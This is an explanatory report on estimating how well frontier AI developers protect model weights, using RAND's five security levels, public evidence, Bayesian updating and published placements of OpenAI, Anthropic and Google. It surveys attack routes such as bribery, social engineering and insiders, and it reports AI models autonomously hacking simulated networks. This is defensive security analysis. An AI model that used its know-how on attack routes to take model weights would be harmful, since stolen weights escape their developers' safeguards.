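# Estimating the security gap between the best- and worst-protected frontier AI developers

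## RAND's five security levels and what a gap between developers means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Some of these companies protect their models against theft better than others, and the security gap is the difference between the best-protected and the worst-protected. Outsiders can't measure this gap directly because no developer has a publicly verified security rating. Most estimates use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report published in May 2024 by the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation.

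The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a file (terabytes in size for the biggest models of 2024), and anyone who copies it can run the model, given enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND (2024) points out that the file contains the result of nearly everything expensive about building a model, so a thief avoids those costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the computing cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The copy runs without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions. The theft therefore matters to people other than the company's shareholders, because a stolen copy can help someone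 mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon if the original can.

### The scale

RAND defines security levels by the attackers they keep out. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation and anything weaker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget for the operation | Team | Time | Starting access and resources |
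|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | up to $1,000 | one person with limited security expertise | several days | none |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals after easy targets | up to $10,000 | one broadly capable person | several weeks | own attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million | ten experienced professionals | several months | major attack infrastructure, no access to the target; insiders have far less money and skill but start with access |
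| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | up to $10 million | 100 people, with skills that include spying and physical operations | a year | vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | years | state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

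Each budget covers only one operation. A spy agency that already has a stock of software flaws and a network of listening posts does not pay for them again with each operation, so a state can do much more with $10 million than a gang can.

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal, or whose account or device a thief uses. The two groups have little in common, but RAND put them in one class because defending against either takes about the same investment. The measures only partly overlap, so a company could be quite good at keeping gangs out and still fall short of SL3 because it has no real defence against a disgruntled researcher.

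The definitions also make weaker claims at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its class of attacker. An SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, and RAND adds that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred of those a year. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attacks that level covers.

### Two descriptions of the same level

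RAND assigns each level an attacker and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level should have. The SL1 list covers ordinary office security, such as multifactor login and access logs. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops, outsiders review the defences, and the company runs a programme for people who report vulnerabilities. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team simulates attacks. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. SL5 keeps the weights, except for production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

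RAND assigned each security measure to the level matching the weakest class of attacker with a realistic chance of carrying out the attack that the measure blocks, then adjusted the results using expert judgement. The benchmarks are therefore an informed guess at what it takes to stop an attacker, and RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime."

A developer can have every measure on RAND's list for a security level and still fail to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. For example, it may have every SL3 measure in place around its main storage but have forgotten a copy of the weights on a test server. Conversely, because the lists are cumulative, a company with excellent isolation but no vulnerability-reporting programme technically misses the SL2 benchmark, though it might well stop an OC3 gang. RAND allows for this, saying that a company may reach the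 same goals by somewhat different means.

A developer can use measures from different levels at once, so a single advanced measure is weak evidence of its overall level. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall, but cites one that already lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. The same company limits outgoing data with network controls, whereas SL4 calls for hardware controls.

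How much a completed list of measures shows about a developer's security also depends on the level. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed on details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

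A developer could keep every SL2 measure in place and still fall below SL2, because attackers' capabilities change while the lists of measures stay the same. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to a set of hacking exercises from an earlier RAND study, in which people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. An AI coding agent solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Nobody was defending the targets, and defenders have AI too, so the result falls well short of showing that amateurs can steal from a frontier developer. Still, $1,000 clearly buys a more capable attack than it did in 2024.

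Where the two descriptions conflict, the attacker should decide. RAND defines the levels by whom they stop, and the measures are evidence about that.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as exploiting an unpatched server, tricking an employee or using a misconfigured permission. Others involve bribes, extortion, a spy who applies for a job, tampered equipment from a supplier or, in the most extreme case, a military takeover of the building.

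Experts scored how feasible each attack method is for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, so they are not the odds of success against a frontier developer, but they do show which attackers can attempt which methods. Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3.

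An attacker can choose any of these vectors. RAND's view is that in most cases weakness to just one vector can compromise an organisation's security, and that spending on one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, better protection against malicious code does not prevent an attacker from bribing an engineer.

RAND does not write this as a formula, but a simple one captures it. Take a route to mean a complete path to the weights, perhaps through several vectors in a row. If ℓ(r) is the strongest class of attacker that the defences along route r can probably stop, the developer's level L is the smallest of these values:

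L = min ℓ(r), over all routes r

Suppose a company's data centre would stop an OC4 operation and its insider-threat programme would stop OC3, but a contractor has a spare copy of the weights behind defences that stop only OC1. The company is at SL1 because its weakest defence determines its level. Doubling the number of guards at the data centre would leave it at SL1, while deleting the spare copy would raise it to SL3.

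Even this overstates the defender's security a little, because small risks add up across routes. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has ten independent routes and a 95% chance of stopping a given attacker on each one. The chance of stopping the attacker on all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which is barely "likely."

### Ranks with unequal steps

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring the distance between them. SL4 is more secure than SL2, but not twice as secure in any sense that RAND defines. RAND describes the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, and the thresholds are not evenly spaced. The last column below uses RAND's scores to count the attack vectors on which the stronger attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding and the weaker one does not.

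| Step | Attacker's budget | Attacker's team | Vectors that newly open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 to SL2 | 10 times larger | same size | 5 |
| SL2 to SL3 | 100 times larger | 10 times larger | 14 |
| SL3 to SL4 | 10 times larger | 10 times larger | 8 |
| SL4 to SL5 | 100 times larger | 10 times larger | 1 |

(Ten vectors are already open to amateurs.)

The step from SL2 to SL3 looks larger than the step from SL3 to SL4 when measured by budget and vectors. But budget doesn't capture all of the second step, because an OC4 attacker has a government behind it. That brings legal cover, intercepted communications and the option of placing its own people inside the company, none of which a criminal gang could buy with an extra $9 million. The step from SL4 to SL5 looks tiny in the last column only because nearly every vector is already open to OC4. OC5 attackers succeed more often with those vectors.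 For example, the score for reaching into a network with no outside connection rises from 2 at OC4 to 4 at OC5.

A one-level gap has no fixed size. The gap between SL2 and SL3 is whether criminals and insiders can get in, while the gap between SL3 and SL4 is whether ordinary state operations can. It is therefore better to give both developers' levels than only the difference. Averages are worse still, and fractions of a level have no official meaning, though people use them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter put two developers "at or just below" level 3. That description makes sense on a continuum, but no one can say how far below level 3 "just below" is.

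### What goes into the gap

A placement is an estimate of the level at which a named developer stands on a given date. The gap is the highest placement in a stated group minus the lowest:

G = max L − min L

The size of the gap depends on which developers are included, because only the best- and worst-protected determine it. If four hypothetical developers were at SL3, SL3, SL2 and SL1, the gap would be two levels. Without the last company, perhaps excluded because its models have fallen behind the frontier, the gap would be one. Adding a company can widen the gap but never narrow it, so estimates that include more companies will tend to be larger even if no company's security has changed. Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, should be excluded. RAND excludes them because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless, and scoring them as zero would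 inflate the gap.

The gap also depends on which models are compared, because a security level applies to a system and one company runs many. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, applies the top level only to "covered models," which a company itself designates as needing that much protection. If one developer keeps its newest model at SL3 and its older ones at SL2, and a rival keeps everything at SL2, the gap between them is one level for the newest models and zero for the older ones.

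A developer may also have newer models than the one it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are probably those that companies use only internally, including research versions without safety guardrails. RAND considers five places where the same model can be: training, research, internal use, the public interface and installations that another organisation runs. By the weakest-route rule, the security level is that of the worst-guarded place. The fairest way to compare developers is probably to take the most capable model that each still keeps secret and consider every place where copies of it exist.

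### Secrets and imitations

Thieves may also want algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building models and can be stolen separately from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the 2024 attacker classes unchanged and defines five parallel levels for such secrets, ISL1 to ISL5. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief a working model at once, stolen methods help with every model the thief goes on to build, provided the thief has the computing power and engineers to use them.

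Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, whereas methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for secrets. Six are new, including former employees and someone reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person know only what their work requires.

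One company can therefore have different security levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a firm that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. It is harder to imagine a firm protecting its methods better than its weights, because weights reveal some of the methods behind them, and the authors treat adequate protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting the methods. If they are right, the security level of a developer's weights roughly limits how secure its methods can be, and the gap between two developers could be larger or smaller for methods than for weights.

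A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it many questions through the public interface and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. RAND's 2024 report does not clearly separate it from theft. The report leaves the misuse of legitimate interfaces out of scope, yet includes distillation among its 38 vectors, with a score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs that a rival could use for distillation as an asset separate from the weights.

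It seems better to exclude distillation from the gap, because the copier gets an imitation of the model rather than its weights, and because a company's exposure depends heavily on how widely it sells access, however well it guards its servers. If distillation counted in full, the weakest-route rule could lower every developer with a popular product to a similar level, and the gap would shrink or vanish even if one of them protected its weights far better than another.

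## How public evidence is turned into a security level

An outsider placing a developer on RAND's scale has to rely on company documents, news reports, and what former employees are willing to say. A piece of evidence can set an upper bound (the highest level it leaves plausible), a lower bound (the lowest), or neither.

Public evidence can often set an upper limit on a developer's security level, such as "SL2 at best," but can seldom set a lower one, because a developer is only as secure as the weakest route to its weights. If outsiders learn of one route that a criminal gang could use, they can place the developer below SL3. To show that it is at SL3 or above, someone has to check every route, and public evidence usually concerns only one or two.

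| Evidence | Upper bound? | Lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Published commitments | Sometimes, if the company lists a level as a future goal | No |
| Claims that measures are in place | Only if the company admits a gap | Weak |
| Outside audits and certificates | Yes, if the auditor finds a serious failing | Yes, if the audit covers every place that holds the weights |
| Break-ins | Yes, if enough of the details are public | No |
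| Bug-bounty results | Rarely | No |
| Staffing and job advertisements | Sometimes, if the team is tiny | No |
| Remarks by former staff | Yes, if specific, for the time they worked there | Weak |

### Promises and claims

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated policies in 2025 on how they will manage the risks of more capable models, and notes that most risk management remains voluntary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists weight security among the shared elements and describes it as measures that "will be taken." A promise of future security sets no lower bound on present security. Many of these promises also take effect only once a model crosses some threshold of dangerous capability, so a company that has promised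 SL3 can be at SL2 today without breaking its promise.

A company's policy can unintentionally reveal an upper bound on its security level. If the company describes its current controls as normal industry practice and lists SL3 as the next step, it was presumably below SL3 when it wrote the policy. This biases estimates against candid companies, because outsiders have no similar evidence for lowering their estimate of a company with no policy.

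Claims about measures already in place are better evidence, but they are often vague. Before releasing a model called Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls to make them "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities." Even if that is true, a reader can't tell from it whether the controls would stop a gang, let alone a spy agency.

Even a precise claim usually covers only a few routes of attack. If a company says that all its staff log in with hardware security keys, outsiders learn something about its exposure to stolen passwords but nothing about its exposure to bribery. Companies also choose which measures to mention, and they rarely list the ones they lack. However, a detailed account that covers most of RAND's SL2 list makes SL1 less likely, which is why claims can support a weak lower bound in the table.

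### Audits and certificates

An outside check is stronger evidence because the company isn't assessing itself. RAND's benchmarks include external reviews at SL2, NIST SP 800-171 at SL3, and FedRAMP High at SL4. NIST SP 800-171 is a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and FedRAMP High is the strictest tier of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services.

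FedRAMP High approval is only one of about 40 items on the SL4 list, so it is not enough to place a company at SL4. It also covers only the system the company submitted. A developer could earn it for a chatbot sold to government agencies while keeping the weights of its newest model on a research cluster that no assessor has visited.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack a standard feature of more established industries, independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. An audit at the lowest level would leave many routes to the weights unexamined, so it could support only a weak lower bound.

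Some audits include a simulated attack. If hired hackers with $10,000 reach the weights, the company is very probably below SL2. If a team with $1 million fails, that is some evidence for SL3, though hired hackers work under rules that real criminals ignore, such as a ban on blackmailing engineers. Companies also have more reason to publish a test they passed than one they failed. Leaked reviews, like those Faisal reported in December 2026, avoid this bias, but the reader then depends on a journalist's summary of what unnamed people said about a document.

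### Break-ins

A break-in should lower a developer's estimated security level only when outsiders know how capable the attacker was, what the attacker reached, and how close that was to the model weights.

The attacker's identity matters because a break-in by a leading spy agency is compatible with SL3, which doesn't require protection against states. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, lists Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency among the sophisticated organisations that have suffered hacks or leaks. The same break-in by one amateur would point to SL1. But outsiders often have only the victim's account of who did it, and victims have a motive to call their attackers sophisticated. Even a confirmed break-in by a gang doesn't rule out SL3, since a system that can "likely" stop gangs will sometimes fail.

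RAND's scoring sensibly counts an attack as successful only if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights. Running malicious code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count, but exploiting the same flaw does count if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A theft of customers' email addresses could therefore be a serious privacy breach but barely affect the estimate.

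It is harder than it looks to judge how close a breach came to anything important. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, one that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. On its own, that first step would have seemed far from anything important. Attackers can also go through suppliers. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others.

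Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, also describes how a group called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. He says it is only a slight exaggeration to call the group a bunch of teenagers. They got in by tricking people, without using any secret software flaws. Lapsus$ is a fairly weak attacker, and Ladish treats it as the kind of group that SL3 should stop. If the same thing happened to a frontier AI developer, and the stolen passwords were enough to reach the weights, the developer would be at SL2 at best. If reaching the weights also took a hardware key and a colleague's approval, the theft would be much weaker evidence of the developer's level.

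### Bugs, job advertisements and former employees

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report security flaws. The number of flaws they find depends on how many people are looking, how well the company pays and how much software it has. A high count may just mean that the programme works, and the company can now fix the flaws reported. A report sets an upper bound on the company's security level only if it shows that a weak attacker could have used the flaw to get to the model weights, and companies seldom publish that much detail.

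Vulnerability counts from different years are especially hard to compare now that AI helps to find flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, though the kernel had not suddenly become that much less secure.

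A very small security team can set an upper bound on a developer's security level. RAND's SL2 list calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times, and its SL3 list adds people with experience of long-running intrusions by skilled attackers. Ladish recalls that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. Two part-time staff could hardly provide the constant cover on the SL2 list. A developer's large team is weaker evidence of its level, because big companies have more to defend and outsiders can't see how the team spends its time.

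Job advertisements are ambiguous evidence of a developer's security. If a developer advertises for someone to run its insider-threat programme, it may have no such programme, or it may have a good one whose manager has just left. The advert does at least show that the company is willing to pay someone to work on the problem.

Former employees have seen a developer's security from the inside. A specific memory, such as any researcher being able to download the weights, sets an upper bound on the security level during the time that person worked there. But their knowledge can go out of date. Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and gave his talk in February 2024, by which time the security team had grown to a few dozen people. When he published the talk about five months later, he added that his comments about the company reflected his outside understanding at the time of the talk.

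Employee accounts also depend on who is willing and able to speak, since some people leave on bad terms and others sign confidentiality agreements. The more tightly a company restricts information, the less any one employee can know about its defences, so a former researcher at a very secure company may have little to tell. A confident account of the whole company's security should probably come from someone who worked on security.

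### How far to move an estimate

Most of this evidence makes some levels more likely without ruling any out. Bayesian updating is the standard way to handle that. The analyst starts with a probability for each level, estimates how likely the evidence would be if the developer were at that level (the likelihood), multiplies the two and rescales the results to total 100%. In symbols:

P(level | evidence) = P(level) × P(evidence | level) ÷ P(evidence)

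In an example with illustrative numbers, an analyst thinks a developer has a 20% chance of being at SL1, 50% at SL2 and 30% at SL3. A small team then breaks into the company but does not reach the weights. The analyst judges that the probability of such a break-in happening and becoming public in a given period is 0.6 at SL1, 0.4 at SL2 and 0.2 at SL3.

| Level | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
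|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 32% |
| SL2 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 53% |
| SL3 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 16% |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column (which totals 101% because of rounding). The probability of SL3 has roughly halved, but SL2 is still the most likely level, and its probability has hardly changed.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the answer. Likelihoods of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 would give the same answer as any others in the ratio 3:2:1, so the analyst needs to know only how much more common break-ins are at badly protected companies, not how common they are overall.

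That contrast is hard to estimate, and the result is sensitive to it. If the analyst halves it by using likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the estimate becomes 26% SL1, 51% SL2 and 23% SL3, so each of the outer levels moves only about half as far as before. The contrast depends on the details of the break-in. If nobody knows who the attackers were, or if they got in through a supplier that well-protected companies also use, the event would be almost as likely at SL3 as at SL1. If the likelihoods were equal, the estimate wouldn't change.

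A common mistake is to count the same event twice. Three news articles about one break-in are one piece of evidence. So are a leaked review and a former employee's remark, if the employee was the source for the review. Applying the original likelihoods twice to a single event would raise the probability of SL1 to 44% and cut that of SL3 to 7%.

### Thefts that nobody hears about

A lack of reported thefts is also evidence of good security, but it is weak. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Skilled thieves also have reason to keep quiet, since a company that notices can close the route they used.

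Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Leaks offer a rare check on these claims. The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that American spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. According to Ladish, comparing leaked NSA target lists with public disclosures shows that most of the targets were never publicly identified as victims.

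Sometimes defenders don't know what to look for. Lahav and Nevo give the example of reading a computer's contents from the electromagnetic radiation it gives off. A researcher published the technique in 1985, but many governments had been using it since the Second World War.

Under the updating method, a year with no publicly reported weight theft barely changes the estimate of a developer's security level if most thefts stay secret. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the chance of a weight theft in a year is 40% at SL1, 20% at SL2 and 10% at SL3, and that the public hears of one theft in five. The chance of hearing of no theft is then 92%, 96% and 98%, respectively. If the initial probabilities that the developer is at SL1, SL2 and SL3 are 20%, 50% and 30%, a year with no reported theft changes them to 19%, 50% and 31%. If the public heard of every theft, the same year would change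 them to 15%, 51% and 34%.

A lack of reported breaches is slightly more informative about weak attackers than strong ones, because weak attackers are more likely to reveal themselves. Lapsus$ boasted about its hacks, and extortionists have to contact their victims. The absence of reports is therefore modest evidence that amateurs and some criminals have failed to breach a developer, but almost no evidence that a spy agency has failed.

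Companies disclose different shares of their security incidents, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. If one developer has five incidents in a year and publishes four, while another has twenty and publishes two, the first looks twice as bad in the public record despite having a quarter as many incidents. Companies that monitor their systems well also detect more intrusions, so a badly protected company may report few incidents partly because it missed most of them.

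The number of publicly known flaws also depends on how much a company discloses. Lahav and Nevo mention that Meta announced a critical vulnerability in its Llama Stack software, which let attackers run malicious code on the server that stored the weights. A company with the same flaw in private software could have fixed it without telling anyone. An analyst should consider how likely each company's problems are to become public before comparing how many are known.

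### Why placements expire

A company's assigned security level goes out of date even if nothing changes at the company, because RAND defines each level by the attackers a company can likely stop, and attackers improve. RAND's feasibility scores reflect what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned at the time that some scores might change substantially.

AI is quickly changing what attackers can do. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had not planted a way in. Eight months earlier, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra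 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 on the harder network, which is less than the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur attacker.

The result does not show that amateurs can now break into well-defended companies, partly because the institute switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version of the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions that helped the models. No security team was watching or responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

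The safeguards may not hold attackers back for long, because other developers publish models that anyone can run without such safeguards. The AI news site The Decoder reports the institute's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on narrow hacking tasks and seven on simulated networks. The institute considers the seven-month figure less certain because it rests on fewer tests. The lag could also lengthen after a jump as large as the recent one. Still, a year-old placement may describe defences against attackers who had much weaker tools.

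Real attacks have taken longer to change than test results. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September. The agency said attackers were using AI to work faster, more cheaply and at a larger scale, and that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. RAND's weaker classes of attacker differ in money, people and time, so faster and cheaper attacks can lower a developer's security level even if they exploit known weaknesses.

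The effect is probably largest at the bottom of the scale, so an old placement at SL1 or SL2 is likely more outdated than an equally old one at SL4 would be. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite." States also have advantages that a better hacking tool doesn't provide.

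An analyst can include this in the estimate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that attackers have improved enough since the last estimate to lower the developer by one level, with a developer already at SL1 staying there. An estimate of 20% SL1, 50% SL2 and 30% SL3 then becomes 30%, 46% and 24%. This is a slightly bigger shift towards SL1 than the break-in produced with the weaker likelihoods, even though there was no news about the company.

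Defenders also improve, so an old placement can be too low. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers to a few dozen people in about two years, and an estimate from 2022 would have reflected none of that growth. The main danger in estimating the gap between developers is comparing placements from different dates. If an analyst put one company at SL3 in 2024 and another at SL2 in late 2026, the apparent one-level gap might come entirely from the two years in between.

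## Published estimates of where developers stand

Few people have published estimates of where AI developers stand on RAND's scale. Most gave one range for the whole industry, and those who named companies focused on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The estimates from 2024 and 2025 are now mostly out of date, since the companies and their attackers have both changed a great deal. They are still worth reviewing because each author meant something slightly different by a level, and later estimates may have borrowed from earlier ones.

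### Guesses from 2024 and 2025

In a February 2024 talk, later published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish offered an "informed guess" that most AI developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He thought they were fairly safe from opportunistic attackers, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and not safe even from moderately resourced attacks by states. He said this might vary quite a bit by company but did not name any companies.

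By RAND's definitions, a company that has passed SL2 but hasn't reached SL3 is at SL2, so that is the natural reading of Ladish's guess. Even that may be slightly generous. RAND's full report had not come out yet, so he was working from a ten-page interim version and conversations with its authors. He described level 3 as protection against fairly well-resourced non-state attackers and didn't mention insiders, so a company that could stop gangs but not insiders would be at level 3 on his description and at SL2 on RAND's.

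His inside knowledge was also limited to Anthropic up to 2022. His knowledge of "most labs" presumably came from others in the field.

Ladish thought companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and perhaps a few of them to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates security levels for named companies. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. For December 2024, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for the security of their weights, and he thought more established companies such as Google "might be" at level 3.

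Dean chose level 2 because of the risk from insiders. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with the weights in their daily research, and he judged that defences against so many potential thieves fell short of level 3. His case for Google was much weaker, since his only evidence was that the company is more established.

Dean's levels also differ slightly from RAND's. RAND asks whether a system can "likely" stop a class of attacker, whereas Dean asks for a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months. For example, if a company had an 85% chance of stopping a criminal gang or an insider, RAND would presumably put it at SL3 and Dean would put it at level 2, even if they agreed on every fact about the company.

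Because of the two-month limit, the test partly measures how fast data can leave a building. Dean expected the leading model to take up 4 terabytes by the end of 2025, so a thief would have to copy 2 terabytes a month without anyone cutting the connection. (His data table gives 1 terabyte a month, which would take four months.) He describes the main challenge of level 3 as restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres, while RAND doesn't ask for hardware limits on outgoing data until SL4. But the time limit makes his test easier than RAND's in one respect, because a company still passes if a thief needs six months to copy the file.

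Dean gives separate figures for the leading company in each of the United States and China, under the invented names OpenBrain and DeepCent:

| Date | Leading US company | Leading Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 3.3 | 3.4 |

He rounds these down, so the Chinese company starts at level 0, which isn't on RAND's scale but presumably means that the company could not reliably stop even an amateur. But Dean reasoned that DeepSeek, then the leading Chinese developer, had little reason to spend money on security because it published its models and followed closely behind others. So 0.5 is a poor guide to how well a Chinese company would guard weights it wanted to keep secret.

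The jump to 3.4 comes from the scenario's plot. Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026, with the state helping to protect it from American sabotage. The figure describes that imagined project, so it doesn't show where DeepSeek or any other existing company stands.

Dean's placements are his own judgement. He drew on polls of security professionals at two workshops, but none of the published questions covered where developers stood at the time. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no AI company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. These answers fit his placements, since a company at SL2 or SL3 can't keep states out, but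 they would fit a company at SL1 just as well.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights given a month after Dean's forecast, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were "somewhere around just finishing SL2" and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, while some others still seemed to be "at a much lower security point." She named no company in either group and pointed out that none of this information was public.

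The remark about weaker labs is one of the few published clues about the bottom of the range. A company much below SL2 could only be at SL1 or fail to reach it. Thiergart had limited her talk to models whose weights are secret, so she presumably did not mean developers who release their weights. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 list rules that out, so a developer that allowed it would not meet SL2.

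Thiergart probably had better access than Ladish or Dean. She was co-leading an industry task force, which had about 40 members at the time and later drafted the SL5 standard, and she spoke of her dealings with the companies. However, she did not explain how she reached her estimate, and listeners had no way to check it.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, August 2025) relied on what companies had published. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, but complained that the company had written nothing substantive about its security or about which attackers it thought it could stop. He called Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 "totally credible," though the company had not justified it. This is consistent with Dean's suggestion that Google might be at level 3, because a company at SL3 has also passed SL2.

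Stein-Perlman's figure for OpenAI may be based on the company's plans. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an essay on the blog he runs, describes the themes of OpenAI's security plans as sounding like "SL2 or slightly better," which is nearly the same wording as his figure. If he took the figure from the plans, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI had in place.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

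On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal's account of the story, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. This estimate deserves more weight than the older ones because it is recent, names companies, and seems to come from an organised review rather than one person's impression.

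RAND probably carried out the reviews, but this attribution rests on Anthropic, one of the companies under review. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is the most direct statement available about who did them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards that the reviewers used. RAND could easily have done both, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to name the wrong organisation.

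Faisal does not say how or when the reviewers did their work, and names no other developer that they rated. The reviewers may have rated Google without the two sources mentioning it, or may not have reviewed it at all, so its absence is not evidence about its security. Faisal adds that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story and that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

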